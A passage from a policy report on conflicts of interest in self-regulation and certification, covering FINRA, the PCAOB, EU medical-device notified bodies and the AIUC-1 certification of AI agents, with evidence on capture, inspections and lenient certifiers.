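A nominating committee proposes candidates for the elected seats, but others can run if they collect signatures from 3% of the firms in their size group, currently five large firms or 86 small ones.

The board, not the members or investors, chooses the public governors from the committee's candidates, so industry governors help choose the people who are supposed to balance them.

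A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organization. According to Thomas, anyone recently associated with a member firm counts as an industry governor, but older industry jobs don't disqualify anyone from being a public governor. One current public governor used to be chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, another was chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and a third ran investments at the fund company Vanguard. Others are former regulators, and one is the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund, whose interests are much closer to those of ordinary investors.

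Someone who ran Morgan Stanley's computer systems can probably ask FINRA's staff better questions about trading technology than a consumer advocate could. But a long career in finance can leave a person with the industry's assumptions even after their business ties have ended. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* raises concerns about several public governors and proposes an alternative slate. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so its members have their own interest in a stricter FINRA.

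A governor can also acquire industry ties after joining the board. A governor's term ends immediately if a majority of the other governors decide that he or she no longer fits the category of the seat. The rule covers a public governor who takes a consulting contract with a broker, but the hope of such a contract would be much harder to detect, as it was with ICANN's former chair.

FINRA's investments create another possible conflict, because its reserve portfolio includes stocks and bonds. FINRA has a policy to keep investment decisions separate from its regulatory work. Without that policy, it could end up investigating a company whose shares it had chosen to buy.

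### A regulator that owned the market

FINRA's structure came out of a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD both regulated securities dealers and owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded.

Dealers on Nasdaq earned the spread, the gap between the price they offered to pay for a stock and the higher price at which they offered to sell it. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths. If every quote is an even eighth, the narrowest possible spread is 25 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose $250 to the dealer instead of $125.

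Although it looked strict, an NASD rule gave dealers a reason to put pressure on anyone who offered investors a better price. It limited each dealer's spread in a stock to 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in that stock. If those three spreads were all 50 cents, the limit was 62.5 cents. If one of the three dealers then cut its spread to 25 cents, the average would fall to about 42 cents and the limit to about 52 cents, so a rival charging 60 cents would have to cut its spread too.

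In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law (SEC 1996). The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. An appendix to the SEC's report has a section on the NASD's "laxity in rule enforcement" and raises concerns about the spread rule and contested elections.

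This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than the removal of ICANN's price caps did. The NASD's own rules provide the benchmark, and weak enforcement benefited dealers at investors' expense. The SEC also concluded that dealers had gained undue influence over the NASD. Yet the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century before two outside economists made the pricing pattern public.

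In July 1996, while the investigation was still under way, the NASD filed a plan to divide its powers between a regulatory company and the Nasdaq market. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) let the change take effect temporarily. The NASD still owned both companies, so it continued to profit from the market it regulated. It removed this major conflict of interest by selling its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. In 2007 it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

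### Whom FINRA disciplines

Investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on raising money, rarely face FINRA discipline. In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2014) collected disciplinary actions by hand and concluded that FINRA does little to deter bankers' misconduct. Tuch's *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation* gives reason to doubt that cases are few because bankers seldom break the rules. It cites takeovers in which a Delaware court sharply criticized bankers' conduct, including one where the court found that they had "secretly and selfishly" manipulated a sale to earn fees.

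Tuch would still keep self-regulation and improve it, because FINRA can write more detailed rules than lawsuits or SEC enforcement can. Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) call Tuch's conclusions "contestable" and offer a different account of where bankers' professional standards came from. A large company can also hire a second bank to check the first one's advice, so weak discipline of investment bankers probably does less harm than weak discipline of brokers who serve retirees.

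There is more evidence on those brokers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied public records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

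FINRA could have barred more of these people. Tierney (2024) found in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* that FINRA has prioritized bars in disciplinary cases involving overt dishonesty and harm to investors. An adviser who repeatedly sells unsuitable products without lying may therefore stay in business. Egan and colleagues count certain customer settlements as misconduct, and some firms may settle weak complaints to save legal costs. Such settlements make the 7% figure less certain, but they are unlikely to explain the fivefold difference.

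FINRA later adopted a rule aimed at firms that employ many such brokers. Since 2022, it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside, which gives them a financial reason to stop hiring people other firms have dismissed.

#### Choosing the arbitrator

Customers usually have to take complaints about brokers to FINRA's arbitration service instead of a court. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, by Egan, Matvos and Seru, examines roughly 9,000 cases in which both sides received a randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and could reject some of them. Arbitrators who tended to favor the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favor customers.

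The list was random, so the difference had to come from the parties' choices. A large brokerage firm may have faced the same arbitrator several times, so it knows better whom to reject than a customer, who is usually bringing a first and only case. Arbitrators who want more work therefore have a reason to avoid offending firms, much like an auditor who wants next year's contract. The study suggests giving both parties less say in choosing arbitrators, which would bring arbitration closer to the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat.

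#### Erasing complaints

FINRA publishes brokers' records in an online database called BrokerCheck. A broker who wants a customer's complaint erased, or expunged, usually goes through FINRA arbitration. InvestmentNews' *Federal court blocks advisor's direct lawsuit against FINRA over BrokerCheck complaints* reports that a judge refused to let one adviser sue FINRA directly.

Under the old procedure, a broker who wanted a customer complaint expunged could bring the claim against the firm that had reported it. The firm often had no reason to object, and the customer often stayed away, so arbitrators heard only one side. Brokers who had won expungement were later about three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct. If arbitrators had erased only false complaints, these brokers should have been no more likely than average to do so.

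FINRA tightened the expungement procedure in October 2023. When no customer's case is under way, three specially trained arbitrators, chosen at random, now decide these claims, and they must be unanimous. State regulators can also take part, so the broker can face opposition even when neither the firm nor the customer wants to argue. California DFPI's *Admin. Action Cao Yvan Huu Expungement Order Denied* (2026) documents a case in which California's regulator asked the arbitrators to dismiss a broker's claim, and the broker did not get the expungement order.

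#### Fewer cases, larger penalties

FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, according to a law firm's analysis reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). InvestmentNews connects the decline to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but cases had been falling for about a decade.

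In the same analysis, the law firm found that fines, restitution and repaid profits together rose by 77%, to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA's own figures for these three items add up to only about $95 million, apparently because the law firm counted restitution differently. Fines alone rose in both sets of figures.

This pattern could mean that FINRA is dropping trivial cases to concentrate on serious ones, or that it has become lenient but happened to finish a few large cases. FINRA has also expanded a program that lets firms fix some problems informally. This may help customers sooner, but it makes the number of formal cases a poorer measure of how much misconduct FINRA finds.

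In June 2026 FINRA released an outside review of its enforcement program that it had commissioned from a law professor and a former SEC commissioner. Foley & Lardner's *FINRA's Review of Its Enforcement Program* (2026) notes that the review makes 24 recommendations and draws on the views of member firms, their lawyers and FINRA's leaders. Morrison Foerster's *FINRA Enforcement Review Recommends Greater Process, Transparency, and Proportionality* reports that FINRA's chief executive promised to consider the recommendations. Calls for more process, transparency and proportionality address complaints that firms make about FINRA. Tuch, and Egan and colleagues, raise the opposite concern, that people who harm clients face too few consequences.

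### Who checks the supervisor

The SEC's review of individual cases mainly protects FINRA's members. A firm that FINRA fines can appeal to the SEC, but an investor whose complaint FINRA drops has no equivalent appeal. The SEC can catch leniency only by examining FINRA's work more broadly, as it eventually did with the NASD.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered an outside study of the SEC, which the Boston Consulting Group delivered in March 2011. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported that the study found the SEC had no consistent set of measures for judging FINRA. Self-regulatory organizations also didn't have to report regularly to the SEC on their regulatory work. Richard Ketchum, then FINRA's chief executive, said the SEC had an effective program for overseeing FINRA.

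The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, also reviews the SEC's oversight of FINRA. In 2012, the office found that the SEC had focused on FINRA's regulatory programs and had done little or no review of its governance and executive pay. The SEC might therefore have missed any industry influence exerted through FINRA's board.

The SEC sometimes overrules FINRA. The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine* reports that the SEC canceled $1.6 million in fines against a brokerage firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, and three of its officers. The firm's lawyers called the decision "extremely rare". Rare reversals could mean that FINRA usually gets its cases right or that the SEC usually defers to it.

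Courts provide another check. In 2021 a company that sells variable annuities and life insurance asked the SEC to cancel or change three of FINRA's arbitration rules, and the SEC refused. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court sent the matter back to the SEC because it had not adequately explained its refusal. The court didn't decide whether the rules were lawful, so the company still had no final answer after five years.

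### An arm of the government?

Other critics say the SEC's control has gone too far. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the industry to take the lead while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door and hoped never to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, says the SEC gained much more control after 1975, through formal approval of rules and informal pressure. It accepts that some of this increase was justified but warns that self-regulation can gradually become federal administration in practice.

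Other critics say FINRA is not accountable enough. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called self-regulatory organizations an "administrative state inside the administrative state". On this view, FINRA exercises government power, but voters cannot remove its officials.

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let Congress use private regulators only if a government agency keeps control of the delegated decisions. In practice, the agency must be able to approve, reject or change what the private body does.

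#### Alpine Securities

After financial trouble in 2018, Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm in Salt Lake City and an affiliate of Scottsdale Capital Advisors, replaced a $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly one, a 600-fold increase. In 2022 a FINRA panel ruled that the fees were unreasonable and that Alpine had also misused customers' property. It ordered Alpine to stop charging the fees, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and leave FINRA. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, and Alpine then sued to have FINRA declared unconstitutional.

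In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before the SEC could review it. Alpine could have asked the SEC for a delay, but the SEC treats such delays as exceptional.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this procedure was probably unconstitutional. FINRA can refund a fine if the SEC reverses it, but a brokerage firm forced to close for a year may have no business left to reopen. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had let the deadline for seeking review pass. It let the disciplinary case continue because the SEC could undo lesser penalties later. One judge would have stopped the whole proceeding.

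The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that FINRA proposed a rule change the same day, and FINRA now has to wait for SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect. The change makes FINRA somewhat slower to expel firms that may still be harming customers, although the SEC can bring its own case against such a firm.

In April 2026 a federal trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and found that the court lacked jurisdiction over the eighth. Howell held that FINRA is a private organization under sufficient SEC control. One of Alpine's lawyers told Financial Planning that the firm would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's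 constitutionality*).

A lawyer in other cases against FINRA objects that the SEC reviews a record produced by FINRA's own procedure, while a regular court would give the accused firm more chances to add evidence. This objection is stronger than Alpine's claim that FINRA is part of the government. If FINRA leaves something important out of the record, even a careful SEC review may miss it. An appeal body for AI certificates would have the same problem if it saw only the certifier's file.

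#### Juries and compulsory membership

Other challenges are still open. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a brokerage firm's owner who had never registered with it (*Smith v. SEC*). FINRA had barred the owner for life and ordered restitution of more than $130,000. The owner claimed the right to a jury trial too late, but Quinn Emanuel reports that the court thought the argument might otherwise have succeeded. In April 2026 two brokerage firms and their chief executive sued in Delaware, making the jury argument and several others. In July the Washington Legal Foundation asked the D.C. Circuit in *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026) to cancel FINRA penalties because no constitutional officeholder had appointed its hearing officers.

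One judge in the *Smith* case questioned whether Congress can make people give up a jury trial to hold a job, but did not decide the issue, which affects FINRA's whole structure. When membership was voluntary, a broker who joined could be said to have accepted the association's private hearings. Since 1983, brokers have had to accept them or find other work.

Compulsory membership keeps brokers from shopping for a lenient regulator, but it also makes FINRA vulnerable to these lawsuits. A voluntary certifier of AI agents would avoid most of the constitutional problem, but developers could shop for a more lenient certifier.

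## Company auditing and medical devices: oversight rebuilt after failure

Until 2002, the firms that audited American companies funded their own overseer, which had none of FINRA's legal powers. Congress replaced it after the energy company Enron collapsed. European governments responded to a breast implant scandal by keeping private certifiers for medical devices but supervising them more closely.

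### The Public Oversight Board

Accountants created the Public Oversight Board (POB) in 1977 to head off legislation, after a bribery scandal and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad. About 1,200 accounting firms, which together audited some 17,000 companies, belonged to a section of the profession's trade association, the AICPA. Every three years, each firm hired another firm to examine its work in a peer review. The POB's five members oversaw this system and reported on it publicly.

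Audit firms' dues funded the Public Oversight Board (POB), though its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) states that its independence was "assured" by its power to set its own budget and choose its own members and staff. The SEC had asked the POB to conduct special reviews of whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. On May 3, 2000, the AICPA section told the POB that it would not pay for them. The largest firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but after another 21 months the POB still had not been able to carry them out.

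The firms openly refused to pay for a particular investigation, so this case meets Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of industry action better than most. It doesn't show that the POB had softened its opinions to please the firms, but they didn't need it to if they could block its investigations by withholding funds.

The POB also wanted a formal charter to strengthen its position. Negotiations took more than a year, and the charter of February 2001 capped its funding at $5.2 million, though it allowed more if needed. Charles Bowsher, the POB's last chairman, told a Senate committee in March 2002 that the profession had insisted on the cap.

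Some of the problems Bowsher listed wouldn't have been fixed by more money. Disciplinary investigators couldn't compel testimony and often waited years for lawsuits to end. Peer reviewers skipped any audit under investigation or in litigation, so they missed the ones most likely to be bad. Bowsher thought peer review had brought major improvements in its early years, but by 2002 people were calling it "clubby".

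On January 17, 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new body to oversee auditors. The SEC had discussed the plan with the AICPA and the five largest accounting firms, but not with the Public Oversight Board (POB). Three days later the POB voted to disband, and it closed on May 1. Its report describes the SEC's plan as the immediate trigger and the refusal of funds as one of three earlier contributing events.

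Bowsher had been a partner at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and the POB's vice chairman had been a partner at Price Waterhouse. Their past careers at large firms evidently didn't stop them from challenging those firms, but the POB's dependence on the firms' money was harder to overcome.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. Audit firms no longer fund their overseer. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and broker-dealers, which an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't withhold. Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) puts the fee for 2026 at $306 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million.

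The US Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* also requires that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, he or she must not have practiced in the five years before joining. Members work full time and can't take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed continuing payments such as a pension.

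Congress made the new overseer independent of accountants but not of the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In its last months, the POB had also recommended fees on listed companies, but it proposed that the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury choose the board together, and that only a two-thirds vote of the board itself could remove a member.

PCAOB employees now inspect company auditors, a job that rival firms used to do. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They choose which audits to examine, mostly the riskier ones, and the PCAOB publishes a report on each firm.

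A company still selects and pays its own auditor, but the law moved that decision from managers to a committee of outside directors. This is a step toward the arrangement in Mayhew and Pike's experiment, where auditors violated independence less often when investors hired them.

### Did inspections improve audits?

Audits could have improved after 2002 for many reasons. As the conference paper *Blind Spots* points out, American data can't isolate the effect of inspections, because inspections applied to every auditor of a listed company and began alongside other parts of the same law.

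The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some governments won't allow it. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began, and the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

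Governments that blocked inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that mattered only later, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) makes such differences a less likely explanation. The study covers foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Their audits improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection. American rules for listed companies didn't apply to these clients, so the improvement probably came from the auditors.

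In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) tested whether US audit firms gave more adverse opinions on companies' internal controls after a harsher inspection report. Internal controls are the procedures meant to prevent errors in a company's accounts. American auditors must judge them and give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness. DeFond and Lennox used 13,933 opinions on internal controls from 2010 to 2013. They measured the harshness of a report by the share of the firm's inspected audits in which the PCAOB had found faults in the work on controls. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

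The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a report with a low fault rate (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with a high fault rate (the 90th percentile).

The criticized firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that they got better at detecting errors rather than just quicker to condemn. Audit fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, as they would if auditors were doing more work.

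Auditors still missed a great deal after the improvement. Among clients of the four largest firms (the Big Four) whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong, the share that had received an adverse opinion fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010, then rose to 9.0% in 2013. Inspections partly reversed a decline that occurred under the PCAOB's own supervision. According to the published version of the study (2017), earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved American audits.

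Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used differences in when inspections reached each company to study their effect on investors. According to DeFond and Lennox's summary, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspectors had visited a company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

### Inspectors looking for their next job

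The PCAOB hires many people from audit firms, and some of its inspectors later take jobs at the firms they inspected. In 2015 an inspector named Brian Sweet left for KPMG, one of the Big Four, and took confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to examine. KPMG had been doing worse than its competitors in inspections. A second PCAOB employee joined KPMG soon afterward, and a third, who hoped for a job there, passed on more inspection plans while still at the PCAOB.

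KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the audits that inspectors were about to see. Inspections work by raising q, the chance of exposure in the leniency inequality, for every audit. If inspectors will examine 50 of an audit firm's 1,000 clients and the firm doesn't know which, it has to take care with all 1,000. A firm that knows can tidy up those 50 files and be careless with the other 950, and the inspectors will report that its work has improved.

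A KPMG partner who learned of the 2017 list reported it within the firm, and KPMG told the authorities. The PCAOB had not discovered the leak. KPMG dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice, and in 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty that also covered employees' cheating on training exams.

The PCAOB's safeguards on funding and board membership did not address this problem, because it was individual employees who had the conflict of interest. A waiting period before joining an inspected firm would make any stolen plans out of date, but like the similar rule for ICANN's directors, it would discourage some good recruits. Limiting who can see the list of planned inspections, and choosing some audits to inspect at the last minute, would protect the plans without making recruitment harder. Evaluators of AI agents face the same risk with unpublished tests. If an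 evaluator's employee took the scripted frauds to a developer, the refund agent could pass every test without being able to resist any other fraud.

### A board the SEC can replace

The greatest threat to the PCAOB's independence now comes from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC has since removed four of the five board members. The original law let the SEC remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The Court would probably also have struck down the POB's plan to let only the board remove its members.

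The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and cut its chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. SEC Chair Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, defends the budget as a first step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission. The PCAOB has approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. If the SEC agrees, the 2027 budget will be about 12% below the 2025 level.

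Other changes could weaken oversight. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

The inspection results published on August 13, 2026 were much better than in earlier years. Inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Among the Big Four, the share of such audits was 26% in the 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same period.

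In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this fast. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The final reports on the four firms also had dates spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected. The board's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about that firm.

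Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. Kramer puts the odds that luck explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the audits got better, the inspections got gentler, or the selection of audits changed.

DeFond and Lennox's figures give another reason for caution about any such rate. Between 2010 and 2013, the fault rate in the Big Four's work on internal controls rose from about 4% to 33%, which they attribute to inspectors' growing focus on those controls. If closer scrutiny can raise a fault rate that much, looser scrutiny could presumably lower it just as easily. An independent recheck of a sample of the 2025 inspections would provide better evidence than the published rates.

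None of this yet proves that audit firms have captured the overseer, since a government that dislikes regulation can shrink one without anyone in the industry asking. Listed companies also gained, because the fee they share with broker-dealers fell 18.4% in 2026. Still, Kramer quotes a law firm's advice that there has "never been a better time" for auditors to contest inspectors' findings. In 2002, the power to withhold the overseer's money passed from the audit firms to the SEC.

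### Europe's medical device certifiers

In the European Union, the maker of a hip implant needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell the product. Notified bodies are mostly private companies approved by a national government. The manufacturer can choose one from any member country, and pays it. The certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a government that approved a careless body put patients in every member country at risk. The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some AI systems.

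The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

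PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the case is better evidence of weak checking than of a certifier favoring its client. The EU's top court held in 2017 that the rules hadn't required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless something suggested a problem. Even so, French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

A 2012 investigation came closer to testing for leniency. Reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as makers of a fictitious metal hip implant, similar in design to models known to be dangerous. They found notified bodies willing to help it reach the market. Because the reporters were looking for lenient bodies, their findings show that a manufacturer could find one but don't establish how common they were.

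Until 2013, a national authority could approve a notified body on its own. That year, the EU began requiring experts from the European Commission and other member countries to join the assessment, which makes it harder for one government to be lenient. The Commission also told notified bodies to make unannounced visits to factories.

A stricter regulation, passed in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made surprise visits compulsory and required every notified body to qualify again. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application it withdrew. These two rules address the kind of shopping that Bolton and colleagues wanted to stop among bond issuers. For some of the riskiest implants, an independent expert panel also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence, as a partial back-check. The manufacturer still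 chooses and pays the notified body.

### Fewer certifiers, longer queues

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017, and only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. The European Commission reported that by autumn 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023, fearing shortages, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

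The delays were bad for safety as well as inconvenient, because devices approved under the old rules could stay on sale for years longer. Stricter approval of notified bodies was only one cause. The regulation also required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and to recertify devices already on the market, and it took effect during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The shortage of notified bodies may have helped by lowering p, the chance of losing the client, because a manufacturer that faces a long wait at every other body can't easily threaten to leave its current one. The EU didn't plan this, and it isn't a good way to run a certification system. It would be more orderly to approve enough bodies to do the work and restrict switching directly.

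### Funding, appointment or inspection?

The table separates the changes in each case.

| | US company audits | EU medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor or certifier | The company, as before, but through outside directors | The manufacturer, as before |
| Who funds the overseer | Listed companies and broker-dealers, instead of audit firms | No comparable change |
| Who appoints or approves | The SEC appoints the overseer's board, which used to choose its own members | National authorities approve notified bodies, now with experts from other countries |
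| How inspection works | The overseer's staff inspect audit firms, instead of rival firms | Joint teams assess notified bodies, which must make surprise visits to factories |

Inspection has the best evidence. Lamoreaux compared auditors who were subject to inspection with auditors who were not, and Fung and colleagues found that inspection had effects on companies outside American law. But the inspectors in both studies worked for an overseer that audit firms neither paid nor appointed. The studies can't show whether POB inspectors paid by the firms would have done as well, and the firms' refusal in 2000 suggests that they might never have let those inspectors in.

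That refusal is the main evidence on funding. It shows how firms used their control of the money, but no group of similar overseers kept the old funding and gained the new inspectors, so the effect of funding is hard to separate. The effect of appointment is even harder to separate, because the same law gave the SEC its powers over the board and the budget. American auditors also had other reasons to be careful after 2002. Arthur Andersen had collapsed, and the new law restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients.

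Europe's reform comes closer to testing better inspection without a new source of funding, since manufacturers kept paying the certifiers. But it changed the standard for devices and the supervision of certifiers at the same time, so either change could explain a fall in the number of faulty implants reported. If the number rose, hospitals could just have become better at reporting them.

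## Organizations that certify and evaluate AI agents today

The developer of the refund agent can already buy certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC is a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. Mindgard, which sells adversarial testing (trying to make an agent misbehave), describes AIUC-1 in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) as the only published standard written for agents that comes with both independent certification and adversarial testing.

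AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and approves the audit firms. In forestry, those jobs are split between FSC, the certifiers and ASI.

### How an agent gets its certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC approved, describes four steps:

1. AIUC compares the developer's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and looks for gaps.
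2. AIUC works with the developer to close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic tests, for instance to see whether it invents facts, leaks data or misuses its software tools.
4. An outside audit firm examines the evidence and judges whether the developer meets the standard.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months.

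The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, while KPMG (2026) reports just over 900 for an agent platform it developed. Different agents need different tests, and many tests are variants of the same attack, so these totals are a poor guide to which product was tested more rigorously.

Some AIUC-1 requirements may involve no testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against using an agent for cyberattacks. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

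The developer also has a good deal of control over what AIUC examines. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The refund agent's developer could submit a version that can pay out $50 and then sell shops one that can pay out $200. A shop that saw only the badge on the developer's website wouldn't know which version was certified.

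### Helping the client, then judging it

AIUC helps developers fix their agents and then tests the result. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*, co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that AIUC's smallest client had two or three employees when they began. AIUC had to help that client put security measures in place and fix the faults that testing had found.

The international rules for certifying management systems would prohibit this. Accredia (2020) notes that a certifier may not offer consulting on management systems, even in areas where it has no accreditation. Those rules don't apply to AIUC, which certifies agents, but the reason for them does, since a certifier that has helped design a safeguard has to judge its own work.

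According to a consultant's listing on AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud marketplace, AIUC-1 auditors can't also provide preparatory services. The audit firm Schellman says it acts only as an assessor. So the audit firm, which reads the documents, is barred from consulting, but AIUC, which runs the tests and issues the certificate, is not.

Any tester has to tell a developer what went wrong, and a three-person startup that gets good advice from AIUC will probably sell a safer agent. But participants in Moore and colleagues' second experiment stayed biased toward the side they had advised. AIUC could tell clients what failed and leave the repairs to someone else, though small developers would then have to pay for a separate consultant.

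### Who pays and who supervises

Developers pay AIUC each year, and its founders say prices range from five to six figures. Each developer decides at the end of the year whether to renew, so AIUC faces the same temptation to be lenient as the refund agent's certifier in the leniency inequality.

Since only AIUC runs the tests, a developer can't shop for a more lenient tester without giving up AIUC-1. That keeps p, the chance of losing an unhappy client, lower than it would be if several testers competed. This protection may be temporary, because Mindgard expects other organizations to publish standards for agents, and a developer that failed AIUC's tests could then try a rival.

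Developers can now choose among several audit firms. Schellman was the only one in February 2026, but Sensiba, an accounting firm, has since listed itself alongside Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of a client's policies and controls. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have hurt the credibility of SOC 2, a common report on technology companies' controls. AIUC's tests limit the damage a lenient auditor can do, but they wouldn't reveal, for example, that nobody follows the developer's written plan for handling an incident.

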